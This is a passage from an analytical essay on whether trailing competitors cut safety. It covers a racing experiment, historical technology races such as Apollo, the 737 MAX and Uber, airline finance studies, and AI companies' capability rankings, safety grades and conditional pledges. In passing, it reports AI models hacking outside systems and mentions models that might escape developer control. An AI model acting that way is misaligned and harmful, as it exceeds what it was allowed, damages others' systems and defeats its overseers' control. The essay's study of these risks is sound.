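| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | 66% | 65% | 63% |
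| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | 41% | 45% | 49% |
| Both Unsafe | 65% | 69% | 73% |

Being behind has a statistically significant association with more Unsafe play only in the top row, where the coefficient is −0.296 for each step ahead (p = 0.048, just under the usual 0.05 threshold). Without an adjustment for the player's first choice, the coefficient is −0.238 and is not statistically significant (p = 0.113).

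After a player's own Unsafe move, the effect reversed, and players who were ahead became slightly more likely to play Unsafe. The interaction that measures this change is statistically significant (about 0.47), but the analysis doesn't test whether the reversed effect itself differs from zero.

### Does falling behind drive Unsafe play?

Fernández Domingos and Han's paper states in its title that being behind causes risk-taking. They argue that players don't need to enjoy risk to take it. Once a rival gains speed by playing Unsafe, a player who stays Safe falls behind, and can try to catch up by playing Unsafe too. They conclude that policies should make it easier for competitors to see and trust each other's restraint, for example through monitoring and believable commitments to safety.

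Their evidence for the effect of position is weaker than the title suggests. The top row of the table, where both players were Safe, describes a minority of rounds. That share would be about 17% if the players had chosen independently, and it is somewhat higher because they tended to copy each other. When a single effect of position is estimated across all rounds, players who were further ahead were slightly more likely to play Unsafe, which is the opposite of what the title implies. This effect is not statistically significant at the usual level.

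The players' own choices also determined who was ahead. Each player moves one step per round, or one and a half with an Unsafe choice, so the gap between two players is always half the difference in their numbers of Unsafe choices. Winners played Unsafe more often than losers, but this would have happened even if everyone had chosen by coin toss, because the player with more Unsafe choices always wins.

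This makes it hard to measure the effect of being behind, and the distortion may hide a real effect as easily as create a false one. People who generally prefer Unsafe tend to be ahead and to keep choosing it, which makes leaders look more willing to take risks than being ahead makes them. Adjusting for the first choice removes some of this difference between people and moves the estimated effect of position in the direction that Fernández Domingos and Han expected. The true effect could be larger than their estimate.

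"Falling behind" could also mean losing ground, whether or not the player is already behind. Players who chose Safe while their rival chose Unsafe lost half a step, and they often chose Unsafe in the next round. But they would have done the same if they were simply copying their rival. We can separate the two explanations by comparing rounds that left the gap unchanged. The odds of an Unsafe choice were more than twice as high after both players had chosen Unsafe as after both had chosen Safe, although nobody had lost ground in either case. Copying, or a shared habit of playing Unsafe, must therefore explain at least part of the pattern.

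The importance of the rival's last move also depends on the statistical model. Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered analysis allows for some pairs choosing Unsafe more often than others throughout. In that analysis, the coefficient for the rival's last move falls to 0.28 and is not quite significant. The strongest predictor is the player's own last move, and players are less likely to choose Unsafe if they have just chosen it. The effect of position is about the same size as before but also falls just short of significance.

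The setback rule is another reason for caution. A player who loses the race can never suffer a setback, so someone with no hope of catching up can play Unsafe for the extra 1.4 units per round at no risk. Players could therefore choose Unsafe because they have given up or because they are desperate to catch up. The losses were also private, so the result may not carry over to shared dangers.

Every participant also faced a rival under the same rules. Because no comparison group played alone, the experiment does not show how much of the Unsafe play came from competition and how much from the higher pay.

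### A model with four strategies

Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model to explain why Unsafe play might persist. It contains a population of players who each follow one of four strategies:

- **Always Safe**
- **Always Unsafe**
- **Conditionally Safe**, which starts with Safe and then copies the rival's last move
- **Conditionally Antisocial Safe**, which starts with Unsafe and then copies the rival's last move

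Players tend to imitate strategies that earn more, but they occasionally switch at random. When imitation is strong, Always Unsafe becomes the most common strategy at a maximum risk of 10%, Conditionally Antisocial Safe at 60% and Conditionally Safe at 90%.

Always Safe does badly because a rival can beat it with a single Unsafe move. A player who starts with Unsafe and then copies an Always Safe rival finishes half a step ahead. In a nine-round game where the maximum chance of a setback is 90%, that player wins the whole prize and faces only a 10% chance of a setback.

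Conditionally Safe succeeds at high risk because losing to an Always Unsafe rival leaves a player with more than tying would. Two Always Unsafe players tie, and each keeps an average of 6.8 units when the maximum risk is 90%. A Conditionally Safe player that meets an Always Unsafe rival falls half a step behind in the first round and never catches up. It misses the prize but keeps an average of 16.6 units, because losers cannot suffer setbacks. When the maximum risk is 60%, two Always Unsafe players keep an average of 27.2 units each, so staying behind is no longer worthwhile.

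The model reproduces the main differences between the three versions of the experiment, including the small difference between 60% and 90%. It fits best when imitation is very weak and players switch at random fairly often, so much of the fit comes from this randomness. Matching three median frequencies is also an easy test that many other models might pass.

None of the four strategies depends on the gap between the players. Fernández Domingos and Han describe the two copying strategies as rough stand-ins for a rule of playing Unsafe when far enough behind, which they left out to keep the model simple. Still, if a model can match the overall results without any response to position, those results are weak evidence that position matters.

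### An experiment that could settle the question

A better test would assign the lead at random. Before the first round, a computer could give one player a head start of one or three steps, or leave the two level, and tell both that the choice was random. Their first choices would then show the effect of position alone, because neither would have seen the other move. In later rounds, players could state how they would respond to each possible move by their rival before learning which move the rival had made. That would separate the effect of the gap from the habit of copying the rival.

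The experiment should also vary who bears the harm. In half of the pairs, a setback would wipe out only the earnings of the player who caused it, and in the other half it would wipe out both players' earnings. A laggard's Unsafe choices would need to be able to cause a setback even if that player lost the race, so that being behind no longer removed the danger. The experiment should also vary how much the loser receives if there is no setback. A loser who would receive 60 units has a reason to be careful, while one who would receive nothing has nothing to lose from a shared setback. This payment plays the same role as enmity in the models of AI races.

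Experimenters should also ask players how likely they think they are to win. In Jacober and Santos-Pinto's theory, two equally able players who both greatly overestimate themselves may choose low risk, because each thinks they have an advantage to protect. A confident player who starts one step behind might also behave like a leader.

Such an experiment would need about 180 players in each position to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of position. This assumes that 57% of players who start a step behind choose Unsafe, compared with 43% of those who start a step ahead, as in the top row of the table. Testing whether shared harm eliminates that difference would take about four times as many players, or more than 1,400 in total.

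## Whether those behind cut safety in past races

Past technology races are closer to the problem of AI safety than sport or laboratory games are, because their failures killed people. But they are harder to interpret. Unlike weightlifters, the competitors didn't announce their level of risk in advance, and they sometimes didn't know who was ahead. For each case, the table shows who was ahead, who the decision-makers thought was ahead, and which precaution they weakened. We can also ask whether any evidence connects that choice to their position.

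| Decision | Real position | Believed position | Weakened precaution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US atomic bomb, 1942–45 | Ahead of Germany | Possibly behind, until late 1944 | Cooling time for reactor fuel |
| Voskhod 1, 1964 | Ahead, but with a better American craft on the way | The same | Spacesuits and ejection seats |
| Apollo 1, 1967 | Ahead | Unsure | Protection against fire |
| Soyuz 1, 1967 | Behind | Behind | A successful test without a crew |
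| Apollo 8, 1968 | Ahead | Ahead, but at risk of losing a "first" | A spare engine near the Moon |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2011–17 | Behind Airbus with a more efficient model | Behind | A second sensor and simulator training |
| Uber's test cars, 2017 | Behind Waymo | Behind | A second person in each car |

### A German bomb that did not exist

The United States started its atomic bomb project largely because it feared that Germany would build a bomb first. Germany scaled back its own effort in 1942 and never came close to building one. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to act in 1939, said in 1947 that he would have done nothing if he had known Germany would fail.

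The project's most famous risk is a poor example of a dropped precaution. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that this was very unlikely, though some remained uneasy until the first test, Trinity, in July 1945. Germany had surrendered ten weeks before the test, although *Safety Not Guaranteed* attributes the decision to go ahead partly to fear of a German bomb.

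Hanford, the plant in Washington State that made plutonium for the project, is a clearer example. Its operators processed reactor fuel after only a short cooling period to get the plutonium sooner, and this released radioactive iodine into the air. The iodine loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so another 24 days of cooling would have cut the release to an eighth. The largest releases came in 1945, after American investigators had found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from building a bomb.

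Fear of being behind therefore explains the project's start better than it explains this shortcut. The United States was still at war with Japan, and a project of that size was hard to slow down. The physicist Joseph Rotblat was a rare exception in leaving the project after he learned that there was no German bomb.

The race was also becoming more decisive, as Emery-Xu and colleagues expect when research matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, but by 1942 American officials could forecast how long the work would take. A more decisive race would have encouraged the United States to hurry whether it was ahead or behind.

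### The Moon race

The Soviet Union had launched the first satellite and the first person into space, and it took large risks to achieve more firsts. For Voskhod 1, in October 1964, its engineers fitted three men into a capsule designed for one. To make room, they removed the ejection seat and sent the men up without spacesuits. The crew had no means of escape if the rocket failed soon after launch, and a cabin leak could have killed them. Voskhod 1 flew five months before the first crewed flight of Gemini, the American two-person spacecraft.

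Here the leader cut safety, although it knew its rival was catching up. The same is true of Voskhod 2 in March 1965, when Alexei Leonov made the first spacewalk and had to let air out of his stiffened suit to get back inside.

Soyuz 1 is the Moon race's best example of a laggard taking a reckless risk. By 1967 the Soviet Union was behind. American crews had flown ten Gemini missions, while no Soviet crew had flown since Leonov's. Every uncrewed test flight of the new Soviet spacecraft, Soyuz, had run into serious trouble, but in April its managers launched it with Vladimir Komarov aboard. He died when the parachutes failed. But much of what we know about the political pressure on the engineers comes from diaries and memoirs, so it is hard to tell how much of the haste was due to competition with the Americans and how much to Soviet leaders who wanted a success to celebrate.

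Three months earlier, a fire during a ground test had killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1. NASA's review board found that the sealed cabin contained pressurized oxygen, a lot of flammable material and vulnerable wiring, and that the crew had no quick way out. The people in charge had not classed the test as hazardous. The United States was ahead by then, but it was still working to a deadline President Kennedy had set in 1961, when it was behind. NASA had used pure oxygen in its earlier spacecraft without a fire in flight, so habit may explain the danger as well as haste does.

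In August 1968, NASA managers proposed sending Apollo 8 round the Moon. Its crew would be the first to ride the Saturn V rocket, which had lost two engines on its previous flight. The lunar module was late, so the crew would fly without it and have no backup engine if the main one failed in lunar orbit. This delay was the main reason for the change of plan, but American intelligence had also warned that the Soviet Union might soon send cosmonauts round the Moon. NASA still took more care than the Soviets had with Soyuz 1, fixing the rocket's known faults and testing the spacecraft in Earth orbit first.

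In November 1968 the Soviet Union's uncrewed Zond 6 flew round the Moon, lost cabin pressure and crashed on landing. Soviet managers did not risk a crew on the next flight, even though the Americans were about to beat them. So in the last months of 1968 the United States, which was ahead, took the bigger risk with its astronauts' lives.

### Boeing's answer to Airbus

The best account of the 737 MAX is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. In December 2010, Airbus launched the A320neo, an existing aircraft with new engines that were expected to cut fuel use by up to 15%. The next month, the head of Boeing's airliner division told employees that Boeing would probably build a new small aircraft rather than put new engines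 on the 737.

That spring, the head of American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than a decade, told Boeing that the airline was about to order hundreds from Airbus. Boeing changed its plan, and by the end of August it had launched a 737 with new engines and had commitments for 496 of the planes. An industry analyst estimated that the new engines would cost Boeing about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for an entirely new aircraft.

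The evidence that Boeing's position led to this decision is unusually strong. But putting new engines on an old design does not necessarily cut safety, and Airbus had just done the same. The dangerous choices came later. New software, MCAS, could push the aircraft's nose down automatically, and it relied on a single sensor. A Boeing engineer questioned the reliance on one sensor in December 2015. After redesigning the software in 2016, Boeing did not repeat its analysis of possible failures. It was also determined to avoid simulator training for pilots. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

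The committee links these choices to cost and schedule pressure from competing with Airbus. According to The Hill's *House report rips Boeing, FAA over mistakes before 737 Max crashes*, it found "tremendous financial pressure" to compete with the A320neo. The link is plausible, but the evidence is less direct than for the original decision, and the committee describes other causes too. Former employees blamed a change of culture after Boeing merged with McDonnell Douglas in 1997. Regulators also accepted Boeing's assumptions about how fast pilots would react.

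Boeing was not short of money. Between 2013 and 2019 it spent $60.5 billion on dividends and share buybacks, more than eight times what it is estimated to have saved by not designing a new aircraft. Its safety problems also began before it fell behind. Battery fires grounded its 787 in January 2013, and that aircraft had entered service more than three years before the competing Airbus A350.

### Uber's second operator

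In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The official report, the National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), found that the operator's phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. It also blamed Uber's poor safety culture. The self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division.

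Until autumn 2017, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person. The company told the NTSB that a new tablet had made recording easier and that the change let it run more cars. Morris (2018), in *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash*, writes that some employees had raised safety concerns, and that Uber planned to launch a self-driving service in Arizona by December 2018. Although the second person's main task was to record events, a colleague in the next seat would probably have noticed the television show.

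Haste is harder to blame for another missing safeguard, the Volvo's own automatic braking, which Uber's system switched off. In simulations, that braking prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations. Uber and Volvo said that the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and that the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. This was a real technical problem, but the companies solved it within nine months of the crash.

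Uber was clearly behind Waymo, Google's former self-driving project. 12 News, citing the New York Times, reported that Uber's cars were struggling to average 13 miles between human interventions in Arizona, while Waymo's averaged about 5,600 in California. These numbers exaggerate the gap because Waymo left out most human takeovers from its official count, as BuzzFeed News' *Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber’s Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help* reports.

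Uber's leaders also knew they were behind. Travis Kalanick, its former chief executive, believed the company's survival depended on self-driving cars and was annoyed to be trailing Waymo, according to Levine and Somerville. CBS News reported that Anthony Levandowski, then a senior engineer, texted him about the need to "take all the shortcuts we can find". These messages emerged in a trade secrets lawsuit and do not mention safety tests. Both men had lost their positions before Uber removed the second operator.

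The unit may have been more worried about its own survival by then. According to the New York Times, quoted in Boing Boing (2018), the new chief executive had considered closing the unit, and the Arizona team wanted to impress him with a ride in which no human had to intervene. That would give the team reason to hurry even without a rival.

The number of operators in each car doesn't show whether Uber or Waymo, the leader, was taking more risk. In November 2017, weeks after Uber went from two operators to one, Waymo announced that it was testing cars in Arizona with nobody in the driver's seat. But Waymo's system was much more capable, so having an operator mattered less. To tell which company accepted more danger, we would need to know how likely each car was to hit someone.

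### Why accidents make laggards look worse

Most of these cases are famous because something went wrong, so they are a biased sample. Suppose there are as many laggards as leaders and both skip precautions equally often, but a skipped precaution causes an accident 1% of the time for leaders and 4% of the time for laggards, who are less capable. Laggards would then have four-fifths of the accidents, even though being behind had not made them less careful.

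Hindsight adds to the problem. After a crash, investigators look for signs of pressure, and they are likely to find some because nearly every company is behind some rival in some respect. They have less reason to read the emails of a company that was just as far behind but tested everything. Voskhod and Apollo 8 are useful cases partly because their crews came home, so a list of accidents would miss the risks involved.

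### Airline finances and accidents

Studies of whole industries avoid much of this bias by including companies that had no accidents. Rose's *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990) examined 35 large US passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986. She compared each airline's accidents with its operating margin (profit before interest and tax, as a share of revenue) in the previous year, because an accident can reduce profits.

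An airline whose profit margin was 7.6 percentage points higher had a 7.4% lower accident rate. At the industry's average rate in the early 1980s, that means 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The estimate narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance, but the effect was larger and more certain when Rose compared each airline with itself over time. The result is therefore unlikely to be explained by some airlines having managers who are better at both profits and safety.

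The effect seems to come mainly from smaller airlines. The same rise in margin reduced their accident rate by roughly 15 to 20% but had no clear effect on the largest airlines. The accident figures alone are too imprecise to confirm the difference, but reports of less serious incidents between 1981 and 1986 support it. Rose suggests this may be because large airlines have easier access to money or face stricter inspections.

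A later study of 133 US airlines between 1990 and 2007, by Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University, found a different pattern. According to BYU, accident risk was highest when an airline was close to its profit target, which depended on its own recent results. For every 10% that its performance differed from the target, in either direction, an accident became 7% less likely. By that estimate, an airline 30% below its target would have about a fifth fewer accidents than one on target.

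Rose's results imply that airlines are most dangerous when they are in serious financial trouble, while Madsen's imply that they are most dangerous when they might just reach their target. Olympic weightlifters showed a similar pattern to Madsen's, taking the most risk when a better place was within reach. Madsen's results also imply that an airline slightly above its target is less safe than one far below it.

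Stamolampros (2022), in *Economic Pressures on Airlines’ Safety Performance*, studied pressures that affect all airlines at once. Between 1990 and 2014, a 10% rise in fuel prices was followed three months later by an 8 to 9% increase in accidents and serious incidents, or about one more every two months across the United States. Expensive fuel does not by itself put one airline behind another, so financial pressure may reduce safety even when no airline's rank changes.

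Stamolampros attributes the increase to managers' decisions rather than to stressed staff. Violations of workplace safety rules rose with fuel prices and helped to predict accidents, whereas employees' satisfaction did not. However, the satisfaction data covered only 80 months, compared with 286 for the violations, so the study was less likely to detect an effect of stress. The link with fuel prices was statistically significant only at a three-month delay.

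None of these studies measures an airline's place in a race, and profit is not a measure of it, since a small airline can be profitable and a market leader can lose money. The studies do suggest that tight finances and a nearby target can each weaken safety. A developer that is behind may face one of these pressures, both or neither.

### Real gaps and imagined ones

Competitors act on where they believe they stand, even when they are wrong. In the late 1950s, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of mass-producing long-range missiles, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union might have hundreds by 1959. When better intelligence arrived in 1961, the Soviet Union had 4 and the United States had 40. By 1965 the United States had over 1,000. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat the American build-up as a risky strategy by a country that thought it was behind. It is good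 evidence that belief drove the pace, but it doesn't show that the missiles were built less carefully.

The United States moved slowly because it made the opposite mistake. American officials underestimated Soviet progress before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, and President Eisenhower gave speed a low priority. The country did not hurry until it learned it was behind. Its attempt to launch a satellite that December failed, but it put one into orbit in January. Similarly, South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1990, and Emery-Xu and colleagues note that its rivals did not race to catch up, because they did not know how far behind they were.

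Whether a competitor hurries therefore seems to depend more on what it believes about its position than on its real position. Real position still affects how dangerous hurrying is, because a less capable developer has more to get wrong. The evidence comes mainly from governments working in secret. Boeing and Uber were behind and knew it, so their cases cannot separate the effect of belief from that of real position. Beliefs also have less influence once a programme is under way. Work at Hanford did not slow after the discovery that Germany had no bomb, and Apollo kept the deadline set when the United States was behind.

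## Whether trailing AI companies and states cut safety more

AI developers are easier to rank than aircraft makers or space programmes. Several groups test new models soon after release, and others grade the companies' safety practices, so we can compare the two rankings. But only about ten companies build the most capable models, and they differ in many ways besides their rank.

### Who is ahead, and by how much

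The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Models now lead the index for less time than they used to. GPT-4 led for about a year after its release in March 2023, but the longest lead since then, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. By Epoch's mid-2026 scores, Google's Gemini 3 Pro led for 23 days in late 2025 before OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro overtook it.

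The margins are also small. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took first place with 161 points to GPT-5.5 Pro's 160, the news site ProPakistani reported. Another Epoch table from that summer puts GPT-5.5 Pro ahead, 161.3 to 161.0. The margin of error for each model runs from about 158 to 170, so either could have been ahead. In November, the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra second on its own index and found that Google's Gemini 4 Neon was only a small improvement on Gemini 4 Carbon.

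Every model that has led Epoch AI's index since 2023 is American. Epoch AI estimates that the best Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months in that time, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Models with open weights, which anyone can download and modify, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months and 8 points since January 2026, according to Epoch AI, and the strongest open models are Chinese.

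Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the gap between American and Chinese models as effectively closed. It relies partly on Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. In March 2026, Anthropic scored 1,503 and DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, scored 1,424. By the usual formula for such ratings, voters would prefer Anthropic's answer about 61% of the time. Many everyday questions don't need a very capable model, so votes can be close even when one model is much better at hard tasks. Still, an official in Washington or Beijing could find credible evidence either that China is level or that it is more than half a year behind.

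### Capability beside safety grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the most detailed comparison of companies' safety practices. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators, such as tests for dangerous capabilities and protection for whistleblowers. One reviewer, Robert Trager, co-wrote *Safety Not Guaranteed*. The table shows the institute's scores, which run from 0 to 4.3, next to Epoch's score for the best model each company had released by 3 June.

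| Company | Capability score | Safety score | Grade in winter 2025 | Grade in summer 2026 | Published safety framework |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 161.3 | 2.28 | C+ | C | Yes |
| Anthropic | 158.3 | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 155.1 | 2.01 | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | 154.6 | 1.32 | D | D+ | Yes |
| Alibaba | 153.2 | 0.87 | D- | D- | No |
| Z.ai | 150.7 | 0.88 | D | D- | No |
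| DeepSeek | 149.7 | 0.47 | D | F | No |
| xAI | 148.9 | 0.65 | D | F | Yes |

In a safety framework, a company explains which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The ninth company, Mistral of France, has no full framework and had the lowest safety score, 0.33. Its Medium 3 model scored 135 on Epoch's index in May 2025, when the best models scored about 147.

The two rankings are nearly the same, with a rank correlation of 0.93 out of 1. The reviewers' grades for risk assessment, the category that comes closest to measuring whether a company skips tests, show much the same divide. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-, while the Chinese companies and Mistral failed. One reviewer found "gaping holes" in xAI's tests, which included nothing on whether its models could automate AI research. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety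 Index Winter 2025* (2025) had already described a clear divide between the top three and everyone else.

Changes at two companies also fit the idea that being behind weakens safety. In July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 matched OpenAI's o3 on Epoch's index. By the end of April 2026, xAI's newest model was 12 points behind OpenAI's, and by summer xAI's safety grade had dropped from D to F. Meta had been well behind with its Llama models, but it came within a point of Google in April with Muse Spark, and its safety grade rose slightly.

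Both cases compare a company with itself, as Rose did with airlines, but there are only two of them, and the institute added indicators for safety incidents and military work to the index between editions. OpenAI's grade also slipped while it was at the top.

### What eight companies can and cannot show

The correlation between capability and safety depends on which capability ranking is used. Among the six companies in the table that also appear in Stanford's Arena figures, the rank correlation with safety scores is 0.89 using Epoch's index but only 0.60 using Arena. Two random orderings of six companies would have a correlation of at least 0.60 about one time in eight. On Arena in March 2026, xAI was second, eight points behind Anthropic, and OpenAI was fourth. If xAI's leaders judge their position by Arena, they don't think of themselves as laggards.

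The grades also measure companies' disclosures better than their practices. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims or easily tell poor disclosure from poor practice. Four companies, including xAI, did not answer its survey. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Those views might lower all the grades, but they would not obviously favor the leaders.

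A more basic problem is that the reviewers graded companies against a fixed standard, regardless of how dangerous their models were. A less capable model may need fewer precautions, just as Waymo's better cars did not need a person behind the wheel. DeepSeek's F therefore does not show that its models were more likely to cause a disaster than those of OpenAI, which earned a C for its safety practices but had a much stronger system.

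### Other reasons for the pattern

Money is the most obvious alternative explanation. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that AI companies spend too little on safety research partly because it has large upfront costs and its benefits spill over to rivals. A smaller company has fewer customers to spread those costs across, so it may do less safety work without meaning to gamble. Trout also lists limited liability as a pressure, since a company cannot lose more than it owns, however much harm it causes.

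Lack of money may help explain why Mistral and some Chinese companies do little, but it cannot explain why xAI does little. Epoch estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, more than seven times as many as training GPT-5. Both figures are speculative, but a company that can buy computing power on that scale can afford a safety team. In 2026 the institute found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team.

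Company culture fits xAI's safety record better than its place in the race does. xAI's safety grade was only a D in winter 2025, a few months after it matched o3. Anthropic's record also fits this explanation. People who left OpenAI partly over safety concerns founded the company, and it had the highest safety score in both editions of the index, although it went two years without leading Epoch's rankings. Trout adds that young industries attract overconfident founders. Such a founder could make a company both careless and certain that it is about to win, whatever its actual place.

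Regulation probably matters too. The reviewers think the Chinese companies' grades largely reflect their country's rules rather than their own initiative. Mistral, however, is based in the European Union, which has some of the world's strictest AI laws. In the United States, the leaders have received more government attention than the laggards, so some of their apparent caution is compliance. The Commerce Department suspended Claude Fable 5 within days of its release in June 2026. OpenAI then limited its first preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*.

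Finally, several of the low scorers release their models' weights. After that, a company can't withdraw the model or stop users from removing its safeguards, and one of the institute's indicators covers protection against such removal. According to Axios, Mistral replied that the index penalizes open models, and that these models let customers build in their own controls and let outsiders check for problems.

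Openness may be a response to being behind, because a company without the best model can still attract users by giving away a good one. Meta released the weights of its Llama models but offers the stronger Muse Spark only through its own service. Alibaba has likewise withheld the weights of Qwen3.7-Max, the most capable Chinese model in Epoch's mid-2026 table. If so, a company's position in the race does affect safety, but through an ordinary business decision rather than a preference for long shots.

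### Decisions made with a rival in mind

Google's response to ChatGPT is a good example of a company hurrying because it had fallen behind, a motive that grades cannot show. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's managers declared a "code red", and in March 2023 Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public. Bloomberg reported that employees who tested Bard had urged the company not to launch it, and that a manager responsible for AI ethics had overruled a risk evaluation that found Bard wasn't ready. She said other senior leaders had taken part in the decision.

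OpenAI has done similar things while at or near the front. In 2024, employees told the Washington Post that the company had squeezed safety tests for GPT-4o into one week to meet a launch date. OpenAI denied cutting corners. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that testers who once had months to examine a model now had days, and that people familiar with the process blamed competition. In September 2026, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (recounted in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

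These cases fit the view that a close pursuer makes the leader careless. They also fit the simpler view that OpenAI hurries whether or not a rival is close behind, since nobody has reported how long its tests would have lasted without one.

Developers usually publish a system card, also called a model card, which describes a model's tests and safeguards. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without one in March 2025 and published the card about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 without one in July 2025 and published the card the following month. Both models were among the best in the world at release, so neither delay shows what companies far behind do. The main finding about the developers furthest behind is that they publish little test evidence.

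### Promises that depend on competitors

Some AI companies' safety policies allow them to relax safeguards if a rival lacks comparable ones. In October 2024, Anthropic stated in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer reached the same dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection. In April 2025, OpenAI adopted a similar clause, which says it may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first 

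announce the change and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

The reasoning is that one company's safeguards achieve little if the same danger already exists elsewhere. That may be true of a model that helps people write malicious software, because a criminal needs only one such model. The argument is much less convincing for a model that might escape its developer's control, because each additional uncontrolled model adds to the danger.

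By mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached specified danger levels, according to the Future of Life Institute. Some made their promises conditional on what competitors did. When Anthropic changed its policy in February 2026, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were pressing ahead. Time reported that Anthropic now promised a delay only if its leaders believed both that the company was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

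This resembles the rule in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a team takes more care the further ahead it is. It also means a company with such a policy would keep going if it fell behind, even if its own models were just as dangerous. Yet Anthropic relaxed its rule in a close race, before it had fallen behind. In the same month, it released Claude Opus 4.6, which scored within a third of a point of the top of Epoch's index.

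A company that wants to launch sooner for revenue can also claim that its rivals leave it no choice, and outsiders can seldom check. Counts of broken promises are misleading too, because only companies that had made a pledge could withdraw it. Accident records make careless laggards look worse than careless leaders, while a list of weakened pledges makes the leaders look worse.

Not all frameworks have become weaker. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Several companies also added safeguards to new models that year because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

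Leaders have sometimes held back a product too. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in spring 2026 because of safety concerns. The model had found thousands of unknown software flaws. Anthropic probably had less to lose by waiting because no rival had released anything comparable, which fits the theory that leaders are more cautious. The decision also shows a weakness of public rankings, which leave out unreleased models. A developer that ranks second may believe it is first because it knows how good its own unreleased models are.

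### Calls to slow down, and the White House Accord

By early June 2026, months before the September calls for pacing, Anthropic and OpenAI had both said they wanted the option to slow or pause frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, they all set similar conditions, requiring well-funded companies in several countries, including China, to stop together on identical terms that others could verify. No company offered to go first, and they left open what would trigger a pause, what would end it and who would decide.

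Dario Amodei's call in September won support from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, who controls xAI. In an open letter, Fudenberg and Koh report, more than 1,300 computer scientists also asked Washington to back joint work with other countries on the tools that pacing would require. Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the established companies and their profits.

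The critics have a point about motive. A limit that held every company to the same speed would preserve the existing order, and Anthropic had taken first place on Epoch's index three months before its chief executive asked for one. But a wish to protect a lead doesn't explain Musk's support, since xAI was well behind on that index and would have been stuck there. Whether a limit protects the leader also depends on its design. The version of pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model allows the follower to race until it draws level, so the leader gives up its lead. Expensive licences or audits would be more likely to protect large companies, because small ones would find them harder to afford.

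A company's leaders may also support conflicting policies. Altman supported pacing, but his colleague Greg Brockman was among the backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that began with more than $100 million and aimed to discourage AI regulation. The fund was struggling by October, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document commits them to four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards. President Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Amodei signed but told reporters it was only a start, according to Basu.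 Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility.

The Accord contains no penalties and no limit on how fast companies develop AI. Gan concludes that it would not slow the race, because each company would still gain as much from speeding up. In Gan's main scenario, making every laboratory spend a quarter of its computing power on safety would still lower the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 54%, but a common limit on research would lower it far more.

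The Accord's signatories include both leading and trailing companies, and all accept the same duties. But xAI would have to do more to meet them, because it would need to build much of what OpenAI and Anthropic already have. Without penalties, this extra work leaves xAI with the least reason to comply. No Chinese developer signed.

### The United States and China

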